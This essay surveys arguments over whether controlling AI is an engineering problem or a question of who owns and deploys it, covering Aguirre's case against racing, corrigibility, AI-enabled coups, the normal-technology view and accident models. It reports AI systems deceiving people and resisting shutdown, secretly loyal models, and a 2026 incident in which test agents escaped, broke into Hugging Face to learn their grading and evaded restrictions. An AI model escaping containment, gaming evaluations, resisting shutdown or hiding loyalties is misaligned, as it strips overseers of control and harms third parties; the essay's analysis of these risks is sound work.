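A well-run reactor has all five properties to some degree. Its operators can work out why the power is rising, choose a different power level, overrule the system that limits power increases, and shut the reactor down. Having some of these properties did not prevent the accident at Chernobyl, where the operators could change the target power level and overrule the automatic controls but could not understand the reactor's behavior or reliably shut it down.

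The list does not specify who should have this control, so a dictator who could understand, redirect and switch off a superintelligence would meet all five requirements. Aguirre knows this and names the concentration of power as a separate danger. But his argument about racing depends only on the claim that nobody, not even a dictator, would meet the requirements.

Aguirre also distinguishes control from alignment, a term he finds imprecise and often confused with control. ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help anyone mix a poison, even an employee of OpenAI, its maker. He thinks the refusal is arguably good, but the software is still not doing what its user told it to do. A far more capable system might act in people's interests against their explicit orders, so it could be aligned in one sense and still be outside their control. ChatGPT's refusal is a weaker example of this, because OpenAI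 designed the refusals and can retrain the model to remove them.

### Why superintelligence might lack them

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are, and any constraints they started with would eventually fail.

This depends on the system opposing its constraints. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally defined one version of corrigibility and proved that a system meeting the definition would shut down when it should, leave people their autonomy and avoid harming its user. Such a system would not be an adversary, but the proof doesn't show how to build one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints it could overcome.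 If it accepted them because it valued them, somebody would already have solved the alignment problem. It might instead accept them because it concluded that keeping people's trust was useful, but then it would obey only as long as it kept reaching that conclusion.

The second argument is that even with perfect alignment, control would be impossible or meaningless, because people would be too slow and would understand too little. Aguirre compares them to the chief executive of a growing company who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, pass at the company. A financial quarter goes by in less than two days of the executive's life. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff then find ways to bypass the boss so that the company can act without waiting. Jack Clark, a co-founder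 of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

Differences in understanding may be harder to fix than differences in speed. Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. In one of his stories, these humans fail to stop a disease from spreading, although they could have found a way if they had spent some time learning about the world. The ants have a kind of control, but they can't ask for anything they have no concept of.

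One reply to the argument from speed is that people already control machines much faster than they are, using devices such as Watt's governor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that people can keep control without approving every action if they use limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures. The slow chief executive could hire a fast auditor. But Watt's governor could be much simpler than the engine because it only had to measure speed, whereas an auditor able to check a superintelligence might have to be another superintelligence, which somebody would then have to control.

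Reactor designers rely on delayed neutrons to keep the chain reaction slow enough to control. One of Aguirre's proposals, a legal cap on the computing power AI systems may use, is similarly meant, in part, to stop them from operating too quickly.

His third argument is that competition encourages companies developing AI to hand decisions over to it, and that AI systems might also spread on their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation could keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to provide essential services afterwards. If an AI ran a city's electricity grid, the mayor might never dare to shut it down, even if the switch worked perfectly. This argument applies to systems far short of superintelligence. But it fits awkwardly with the view that engineering control comes first, because the city in the example lost control through a decision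 about deployment, not a fault in the shutdown mechanism.

Aguirre supports all three arguments with reports of existing AI systems deceiving people and resisting shutdown. Developers can still retrain those systems or switch them off, so the reports are better evidence of a growing problem than of an unsolvable one. He also allows that developers might be able to control superintelligence by mathematically proving properties of their systems and expanding the systems' capabilities gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

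### Does racing give power away?

Aguirre concludes that the race is self-defeating. The winner "would not control or possess it for long if at all", and the race would determine only who released an uncontrollable power into the world.

Justifying the word "absorb" in his subtitle takes an extra step of argument. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money. Even if AI systems acquire a lot of it, Bales treats whether humans would be disempowered as a result as a further question. One company can get rich without making everyone else poor. Control over the AI itself is harder to share, because when a person tries to stop an AI system that is acting to keep running, only one of them can succeed.

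Some arithmetic shows how far the conclusion reaches. Suppose that two countries are racing, and that the winner will be able to steer its system with probability p. A system the winner can steer is worth V to the winner, and one that nobody can steer costs every country L. The winner can then expect

pV − (1 − p)L.

If L is ten times V, this is positive only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A country less confident than that should prefer that nobody build the system.

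Now suppose that the country drops out and its rival builds the system anyway. The country still loses L if nobody can steer it, and loses some other amount, R, if the rival can. It can expect

−pR − (1 − p)L,

which is worse than winning by p(V + R). That difference is positive however small p is, as long as it isn't zero. So unless dropping out would delay the rival or make it more careful, a country that accepts Aguirre's premise has a good reason to want everyone to stop and little reason to stop alone. Aguirre's longer-term proposals accordingly rely on international agreements.

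### Build later, or not at all

*Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but in *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre proposes that governments track and cap the computing power that developers use for AI. Governments would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems and, before anyone built such a system, require a guarantee that it could be controlled. He thinks governments could enforce these rules through the companies that make the specialised chips, because there are only a handful of them. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

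In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban it now, before "another warning shot".

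People who accept the same premise can instead favour solving the engineering problem first and then settling who directs the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes one way to gain the time needed. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the theory is that if states can detect and deter each other's attempts to develop superintelligence, they can delay it until the world is ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a related hope in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expects AI takeover by default, but sees a roughly 25 to 30 per cent chance that countries will coordinate, verify each other's compliance through hardware, and decide democratically what values superintelligent AIs should have.

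Leaders of the companies racing to build AI have also called for more time. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading companies in September 2026 to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, and the White House objected. Goertzel doubts the motives behind the call and rejects the idea that superintelligence would kill everyone.

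The two policies are similar, because Aguirre accepts that people may one day build more independent systems, once they have the science and the institutions to do it safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision. Under both policies, somebody has to stop companies from building systems that they own the means to build. A ban, a cap on computing power and a delay are all forms of deployment control, so even people who think engineering control matters most need deployment control to be in place first.

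### Gabriel's two parts of alignment

The plan to solve the engineering first and settle the rest later assumes that the two tasks can be separated. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) quotes the standard statement of this division, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He divides alignment into a technical part, which is how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which is what values or principles to encode, if any.

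Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the technical and normative parts of alignment are interrelated. He distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, their revealed preferences (what they actually choose), their ideal preferences, their interests or their values. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) explains that the choice among these targets matters to engineers because the data for one may be cheaper or more reliable than the data for another, and this affects which technical methods will work. For example, a rater can check in a few minutes whether a chatbot followed an instruction, but checking whether its advice was good for someone might take ten years.

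The normative part is also different from ownership. Gabriel says theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true ones. A company could own an AI system that followed principles chosen by the public. Answering both of Gabriel's questions would therefore not settle who owns the system or receives its profits.

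### Does the method of steering depend on the goal?

Grietzer and Jha (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research organisation, object to the word "alignment" itself. They count six problems that people call by that name:

- preventing AI agents from taking over;
- making AI's reasoning intelligible to people;
- making AI good at solving the problems its users or designers specify;
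- making sure that AI enhances human agency and does not erode it;
- teaching AI agents a human utility function, meaning a ranking of outcomes by how much people value them;
- making sure that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long term.

Anyone who speaks of "the alignment problem" implicitly assumes that one of these problems is the key to the others. Grietzer and Jha criticise in particular what they call the Berkeley Model, which treats teaching the utility function as the key. They say it assumes "content indifference", the idea that the technical problem of aligning AI to some goal is fully separable from the problem of choosing the goal. They think it equally plausible that a goal that is easy to reach with one training method would be hard to reach with another.

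Some machines are easier to adapt to a new goal than others. Jenkin's governor needed only a different weight to hold a different speed, but a three-way catalytic converter suits only one air-fuel mixture. A petrol engine that ran lean all the time would need different equipment to remove the nitrogen oxides. If AI is more like the converter, engineers who spend ten years perfecting one method of steering it will also have limited the goals that anyone can choose afterwards. The companies that paid for the work will have had the most influence over the choice of method.

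Defenders of the engineering-first view have two good replies. First, content indifference is more plausible for some of Aguirre's five properties than for others. Goal modification may well depend on the goal, but cutting the power to a computer works the same way whatever the computer was doing. Someone could therefore put shutdown and override first without claiming that engineers can aim AI at any goal they like. Second, Grietzer and Jha concede that advanced AI must be "at least minimally controllable" before it can serve a corporation's profit motive. They disagree about the timing, because they want technical safety work and institutional reform to go on together.

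### Collingridge's dilemma

The timetable has another problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can redirect it fairly easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

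Leaded petrol followed this course. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound suppresses engine knock. Public health scientists warned against the fuel in the 1920s, when it was new and would have been easy to drop, but they could not yet show what small doses did to the public. Carmakers then designed engines with higher compression, and refineries produced the fuel those engines needed. The United States did not begin to phase out lead until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

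If governments wait for engineers to work out how to control superintelligence before deciding who may own it, the owners will have had years to entrench themselves. Aguirre notes that AI companies already fight "tooth-and-nail" against substantial regulation. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI, quotes her point that regulation, like any control loop, has time lags, and that standards can take years.

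Supporters of a ban can reply that the dilemma supports their case, since a ban is the early action that Collingridge thought would be easiest. But they still have to persuade governments before the worst effects have appeared, which is the other half of the dilemma. Aguirre tries to do this by arguing from what a superintelligence would be able to do, which doesn't require building one. The scientists who warned about lead in the 1920s also argued ahead of the evidence, and they lost the argument.

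The view that engineering comes first is harder to defend. Its supporters can argue that entrenched ownership of a machine no one can steer is worthless, which is true in the extreme case they have in mind. But companies already sell AI that obeys well enough to make money, and they could use that money to secure their position long before anyone knows whether a superintelligence can be steered. Critics who put ownership first argue that every improvement in steering strengthens whoever owns the AI.

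Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. For AI, that would mean working on shutdown and override early, as Aguirre's requirements suggest, and also writing ownership rules early, while they are still easy to change.

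## The view that the question is who owns and deploys the machine

People who put ownership first do so for different reasons. Some argue that alarm about runaway technology draws attention away from the people directing it. Others fear a machine so obedient that its owner no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. A third group cares more about where a machine is used than about who owns it. These positions rest on different assumptions about how well anyone can control AI, so someone who accepts one may have good reason to reject another.

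### The people behind a runaway technology

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Aguirre directs, asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could reliably control.

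Critics who draw on Karl Marx think the letter contains three misconceptions, one of which is that AI acts from a will of its own. People have credited new machines with a will since the Industrial Revolution. In *Capital* (1867), Marx described the factory as having limbs, organs and "demonic power", and in the 1980s people talked about home computers as if they had intentions. The critics call this animism and explain it as a shortcut, because believing that a chatbot wants something is much easier than studying how it works.

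The critics also call it a misconception that nobody is directing the development of AI. They follow the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that behind industrialisation there are always industrialists. Marx described machinery as demonic, but he also identified a "master" who installed it to make money. The critics find successors to this master at every scale. The American government restricts exports of chips to China to slow Chinese AI. City governments and technology companies in China decide together which AI systems go into the streets. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has planned Neom, a group of new cities that AI and robots are supposed to run, and he has hurried the work to strengthen his own position. The critics conclude that particular people have chosen even the speed of AI development, which makes people feel helpless.

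The last misconception, according to the critics, is that better algorithms and better ethical principles would solve the problem. Gabriel divides alignment into these two parts, and the critics say both leave out politics. Companies pay workers very little to label the data that AI systems learn from and collect more data from the public, but neither group has any say in what the companies build. The critics' remedy is for citizens to take part. They cite Barcelona, where the city has begun to feed residents' opinions into an AI-driven platform for urban government, and San Francisco, where protesters in 2022 stopped the police from deploying robots that could kill.

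The critics are right that the race consists of decisions by companies and governments, which could decide otherwise. They can also act quickly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Someone clearly had control over the models' deployment, even though the result was much broader than the order.

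But the critics go further and say that people already control AI itself, so there is no control to regain. This mistakes control over deployment for operational control. The order to Anthropic determined who could use the two models, but had no bearing on whether the models would do what their users asked. By the same reasoning, Chernobyl's fourth reactor was under control because people knew which ministry was responsible for it.

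The point about animism has a similar gap, because an AI system could go outside its limits without wanting anything. Jenkin's governor had no will, yet it jerked the shaft about when he adjusted it to respond too quickly. The critics concede that the engineers who build large language models do not fully understand them, which is much of what worried the letter's signatories.

Other writers in this tradition make narrower claims that are easier to defend. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), Bender and Muldowney criticize AI systems, the companies that sell them and the governments increasingly in thrall to those companies, but not individual users. They think it a mistake to look for a responsible way to use such products. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits against AI companies, objects to what he calls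 the Skynet fallacy, after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he says that Skynet scenarios mostly express fear and don't help anyone find realistic policies. Yet he thinks it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of containment, and says this is already happening. A critic can therefore blame the companies without believing that they control their machines.

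### A ruler who needs nobody

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI that does exactly what it is told. Their paper *AI-enabled coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and if enough of them do, the government will fall.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and called a general strike, which stopped the city's trams and cut off much of its power and water. Kapp held the government buildings, but civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

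Rulers who know this avoid orders that their own staff might refuse, pay generously for loyalty, and spend heavily on surveillance. Surveillance also takes people, and informants can lie, lose interest or change sides. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of some 16 million.

The next step in the argument is that AI could do this work. If it became good enough at fighting, administration, surveillance and research, a ruler could use it to replace the people who might refuse. If it also obeyed, the ruler would no longer need people's cooperation, a need that had restrained rulers without having to be written into a constitution. A small group might seize power that way, or an elected leader might refuse to leave office.

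Some arithmetic shows why copies of one AI system differ from a staff of people. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and officials, each of whom will go along with a probability of 95 per cent, and suppose they decide independently. The chance that all of them comply is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. Now replace them with 100 copies of an AI system that is also 95 per cent likely to comply. The copies run the same software and will tend to reach the same decision, so the chance that all of them comply is close to 95 per cent. Real officers watch each other before they choose a side, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so 0.6 per cent is too low. The difference is still large. It also works in the other direction, since a model that its developers had successfully trained to refuse to help seize power would refuse in every copy.

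Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could get into this position. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, while serving customers normally until it was time to act on that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, design weapons and break into other people's computers. These routes involve different kinds of control. The head of state has deployment control over an army. The company insider may own nothing and have no authority over how customers use the model, but has chosen a set point that nobody else can see.

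Obedient AI would come close to Ashby's perfect regulator, which lets whoever sets the target determine the outcome. Until now, a state's regulators in this sense have been people with their own opinions about the target. Those opinions could make control less reliable, which citizens had reason to welcome.

This argument also counts against the Marxian critics' remedy. San Francisco's protesters succeeded because elected officials needed their votes, and strikers succeed because employers need their labour. If AI removes those needs, participation loses much of its force. How well participation works therefore depends heavily on the machine's abilities, which the critics of the 2023 letter treated as a distraction from the people behind the machine.

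### Whether the ruler would keep control

All of this depends on the AI obeying. Davidson and colleagues can accept that it might not, because they are describing one danger among several. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre denies that a superintelligence would obey, and would expect the new ruler to lose power to it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further in *The Digital Gorilla*, arguing that certain advanced AI systems are already no longer solely instruments of existing institutions but de facto centres of power, because they shape information and coordinate people's behaviour on a large scale. If so, it would be a mistake to look only at who owns and deploys them. But a system can influence many people and still be under someone's control, as was presumably true of the models that Anthropic disabled within hours.

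One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* joked that if someone told AI systems to take over a country and they handed it to that person, this would be a sign that alignment was working. The systems would indeed have stayed within the limits their user set, but the result would still have been a disaster for nearly everyone. The same participant then argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the means of seizing the country, and they could hardly use other people to monitor it, since they were trying to do without them.

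If that is right, the two dangers are more closely connected than the dispute between the two camps suggests. The officers and clerks who could refuse a dictator could also notice a machine misbehaving and switch it off, so getting rid of them removes both checks. The plotters need their AI to obey only until the coup is complete, and losing control of it a year later would not restore the country's constitution.

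Does work on making AI controllable therefore do harm? Let p be the probability that its owners can steer a very powerful AI system, and q the probability that people who can steer it use it to seize power. Assume, pessimistically, that a system nobody can steer always takes over. The chance of avoiding both kinds of takeover is then

p(1 − q).

If q stays at 0.2 and researchers raise p from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a human takeover rises from 10 to 18 per cent, but the chance of avoiding both rises from 40 to 72 per cent. Better steering is therefore well worth having, even though it makes coups more likely.

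The result changes if q depends on p. People who want to seize power may also fear losing control of their AI, and a method that looked safe would give them one less reason to hold back. Suppose that raising p to 0.9 also raises q to 0.6. The chance of avoiding both takeovers then falls to 36 per cent, which is worse than before the research. This chance is lower than before whenever q rises above about 0.56. Nobody knows how strongly p and q are linked, though a rise in q from 0.2 to above 0.56 would require a very strong link.

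The answer probably also depends on the kind of research. Showing that a model deceives its users helps a dictator much less than methods for making AI follow instructions. Those methods are hard to avoid, because almost any technique that could give an AI good values could also make it obey one person. The person in charge of a powerful project may even think obedience is safer, since it leaves room to correct mistakes.

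Another reply is that a ruler's opponents would also have AI. Whether this helps depends on how far behind they are and how quickly the attacker moves. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), estimate that publicly available AI trails the most capable systems by at most a few months. A lead that short matters little to a company trying to dominate a market for decades, but it could matter in a coup. Kapp's coup was over in four days, and a faster one might be complete long before publicly available AI caught up.

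### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists at Princeton, are better known for arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of. The paper's use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They do not think keeping control requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the idea that AI will determine its own future.

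Narayanan and Kapoor state their central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025): "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations decide to adopt them, and then industries and laws change to suit. Each step takes time. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of the delay is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that hospitals, employers, regulators and users get many chances to shape the result, and that the speed at which laboratories improve their models matters less than people assume.

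This claim is about deployment control and has almost nothing to do with ownership. If a hospital uses a diagnostic system badly, patients suffer whether the system belongs to a company, a state or a cooperative. Bender and Muldowney would disagree, because they think the problem lies in the systems and the companies behind them, so careful use by the hospital would not fix it.

Whether an act is harmful can also depend on its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a dangerous file. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the request comes from a salesperson or a thief. A mail filter at the receiving company is more likely to detect phishing because it can examine the link and the sender, so they would put most of the defence there.

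Misuse needs its own argument, however, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow institutions to adopt a technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in their 2026 essay. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They give the example of fuzzers, programs that throw huge numbers of unusual inputs at software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. There was still harm during the transition, when for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

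They therefore prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on which models companies may release. For cyberattacks, resilience means paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which works whether or not the buyer had help from AI. Restrictions have a single point of failure, because one breakthrough that made capable models cheap to train could defeat them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires a lot of patient cooperation between agencies and legislators, and the US federal government does not have a strong reputation for such cooperation.

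By November 2026 the position had become more explicit about how powerful AI might be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They put many AI chief executives in the corner for people who take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, because those critics also think everything depends on how fast the models improve. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

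Kapoor and colleagues take seriously both AI's power and the obstacles it faces. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so cures will arrive more slowly than candidate drugs. They therefore ask how testing could become faster while remaining safe. They also describe alignment as only one of many defences, and call resilience the most neglected of them.

### When a system leaves its setting

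The normal-technology position depends on AI systems staying within the limits people set. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that they will, and write in the 2025 guide that AI control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They mean that people can impose outside limits on what a system is able to do, whatever its goals. A system with no access to a bank's payment network cannot empty accounts, and it cannot gain access by redesigning itself.

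*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by members of the AI Futures Project, rejects six claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), the two sides nevertheless agree that alignment is unsolved and conclude that AI should not run critical systems autonomously. This limit on deployment partly substitutes for alignment, which no one knows how to achieve.

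Events in 2026 tested confidence in outside limits. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got access to the internet during an evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In other tests, agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

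OpenAI was still testing these agents and had not deployed them in any ordinary sense. No customer had bought them or chosen where they should work. So either development can cause harm before deployment begins, or a test with a route to the internet already counts as deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the second description with little change to their position, though they would have to treat the laboratory as a place of use and call for the same outside limits there as in a hospital or a bank. But their central claim would then be nearly true by definition, because any act that affects the outside world would count as deployment. They already say that many readers find that claim almost tautological.

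Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is stronger. Hugging Face needed good defences whether the intruder was a teenager, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent. The barrier that failed at OpenAI was of a fairly ordinary kind, and engineers can strengthen such barriers without first discovering how to give AI good values. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, most of which saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

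Their claim that control is not particularly hard is weaker. OpenAI is one of the world's most experienced AI developers and had good reason to keep its own tests contained, but its agents still got out. Outside limits have to hold against a system that is searching for ways around them, and more capable systems search better. The escape shows that a competent company can fail to contain present-day systems, though not that containment is impossible.

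Slow adoption gives no protection here either. A hospital can take years to approve a new system, retrain its staff and change its records, which gives people time to find and correct mistakes. The agents that entered Hugging Face skipped this process, as a criminal would. For a system that leaves its setting, the normal-technology position has to rely entirely on outside limits and on the defences of whoever the system reaches.

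People who put ownership first can still easily say who was responsible, because OpenAI owned the agents and chose to run the test. But the agents could attack Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI choosing it as a target. Making the company pay for the damage would give its managers a strong reason to spend more on containment, though its engineers would still have to build a barrier that worked.

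## The view that the two are levels of one system

Before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, engineers had built a barrier that leaked, and managers had decided to run the test behind it. The first two views treat these as different kinds of failure, while the third treats them as one kind of failure at two levels. The engineers had to keep the agents inside the barrier, the managers had to make sure the barrier suited the test, and a regulator could have checked on the managers.

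The case against a sharp distinction is that the set point, a control loop's target, does not clearly separate the loop from whoever chooses the target. In the petrol engine that Fiengo and colleagues studied, a second control loop chose the first loop's target. An engineer chose the second loop's target, a carmaker instructed the engineer, and emissions laws limited the carmaker. Each level's decision becomes the target of the level below, so it is hard to say where operation ends and deployment begins.

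### Accidents as failures of a hierarchy

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson turned this idea into a theory of accidents. Investigators traditionally look for a chain of events that ends in the accident. The basic concept of her model, STAMP, is instead the constraint, as Leveson, Daouk and colleagues explain in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*. A constraint is a condition that must always hold, such as "the pressure in this boiler stays below ten bar".

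Several levels enforce that constraint. A safety valve, for example, lets out steam when the pressure gets too high. The operator tests the valve, the company gives the operator time and money for testing, an inspector checks the company's records, and a legislature decides what the inspector may demand. Each level sends instructions down and needs reports back. It also needs a roughly correct idea of what is going on below, because a company that wrongly believes its operators test the valve every week won't send anyone to check.

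*Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's view that accidents happen because of "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" at each level of the system. Leveson told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the design and in how the parts interact.

She also warns against blaming the people at the bottom. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells one of her examples, from late nineteenth-century railroads. In seven years, about 16,000 workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Managers blamed the workers' errors. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand.

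Leveson's group applied the model to Walkerton, a town of about 4,800 people in Ontario. In May 2000 contaminated tap water made about half of them ill, and seven people died. Heavy rain had washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well, and the well water got too little chlorine to kill them. The operators were supposed to measure the remaining chlorine every day, but they often skipped the test and wrote invented figures in the log, partly because they thought the untreated water was safe and drank it themselves. The commissioners who oversaw the town's utilities left water quality to the manager.

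The provincial environment ministry had approved the well in 1978 without requiring a continuous chlorine monitor, and its later inspections did not correct the omission. A judicial inquiry found that such a monitor would have prevented the outbreak. The provincial government, a level above the ministry, had cut the ministry's budget and in 1996 stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratories. Towns hired private laboratories instead, but no law required those laboratories to report bad results to health officials. When one of them found contamination in Walkerton, it told only the utility, whose manager hid the results from health officials who asked about the water. The inquiry estimated that 300 to 400 people would have escaped illness if he had told them.

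Walkerton is good evidence for the third view. People who had probably never seen the well changed the province's testing arrangements, and the town lost a warning that could have reached health officials days earlier. But the case is unusually simple, because nobody disputed who owned the well or what it was for, and everyone from the operators to the premier at least claimed to want safe water.

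Organisations may also depend less on hierarchy than the model implies. In *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, Lintern and Kugler contrast hierarchical control with an approach from management science in which people at every level watch for small signs of trouble and act on them without waiting for instructions. A mindful operator at Walkerton might have raised the chlorine dose after the rain, whatever the ministry required.

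### Control relative to a person and a level

Leveson's model is about safety. Chin and colleagues extend its structure to any goal that somebody can set and reliably achieve, except for outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. In their framework, control has four requirements.

Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change, which a deadlocked parliament cannot do. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. For a truck driver, this loop can break when low sun hides the road, the driver is too drunk to react, or the brakes fail.

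The next requirement is enough *variety*, a term from Ashby that means a large enough range of responses for the disturbances that may arise. Suppose that twelve kinds of disturbance can affect a machine, that its operator has three possible responses, and that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. Even an operator who always picks the best response cannot get the number of possible results below

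12/3 = 4.

If only one of the four is acceptable, more skill will not help, and the operator needs more responses. Fewer responses may also be available at certain times of day. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, and Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues mention two Amazon booksellers whose software priced the same book. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one passed $23 million. Both programs followed their rules, but nobody was going to buy the book. A maximum price, set one level up, would have prevented this.

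Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If a driver steals a loaded truck, the driver is in control because he or she decides where it goes. The delivery company has lost control, although nothing is wrong with the truck. The level of a decision is relative too. Hiring one driver is routine for the company, but taking the job may be one of the driver's biggest decisions that year.

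The same accident can look like a different failure from each level. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on an unusually cold morning. To an engineer this was a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the cold. But NASA had launched despite engineers' warnings, while under pressure that a better seal would not have removed. Chin and colleagues quote an official finding that the drive for 24 flights a year put this pressure on the whole agency, and that Congress and the administration had helped to create it.

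The framework is useful for finding causes like these, but it is broad enough to group together problems that need different responses. Under it, a stolen truck and a broken axle both count as the company losing control of its deliveries, although the company needs the police for the first and a mechanic for the second.

### Machines that shape the levels above them

In Leveson's hierarchy, authority runs downward and the machine is at the bottom. Langdon Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, "Modern Technology" issue, 1980) that machines can also affect who ends up at the top. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people.

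Winner's weaker claim is that a design can favour one such arrangement. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had destroyed the union, as he had intended.

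A design can have such effects without anyone intending them. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. The machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the decade about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knew of nobody who thought these changes were the result of a plot.

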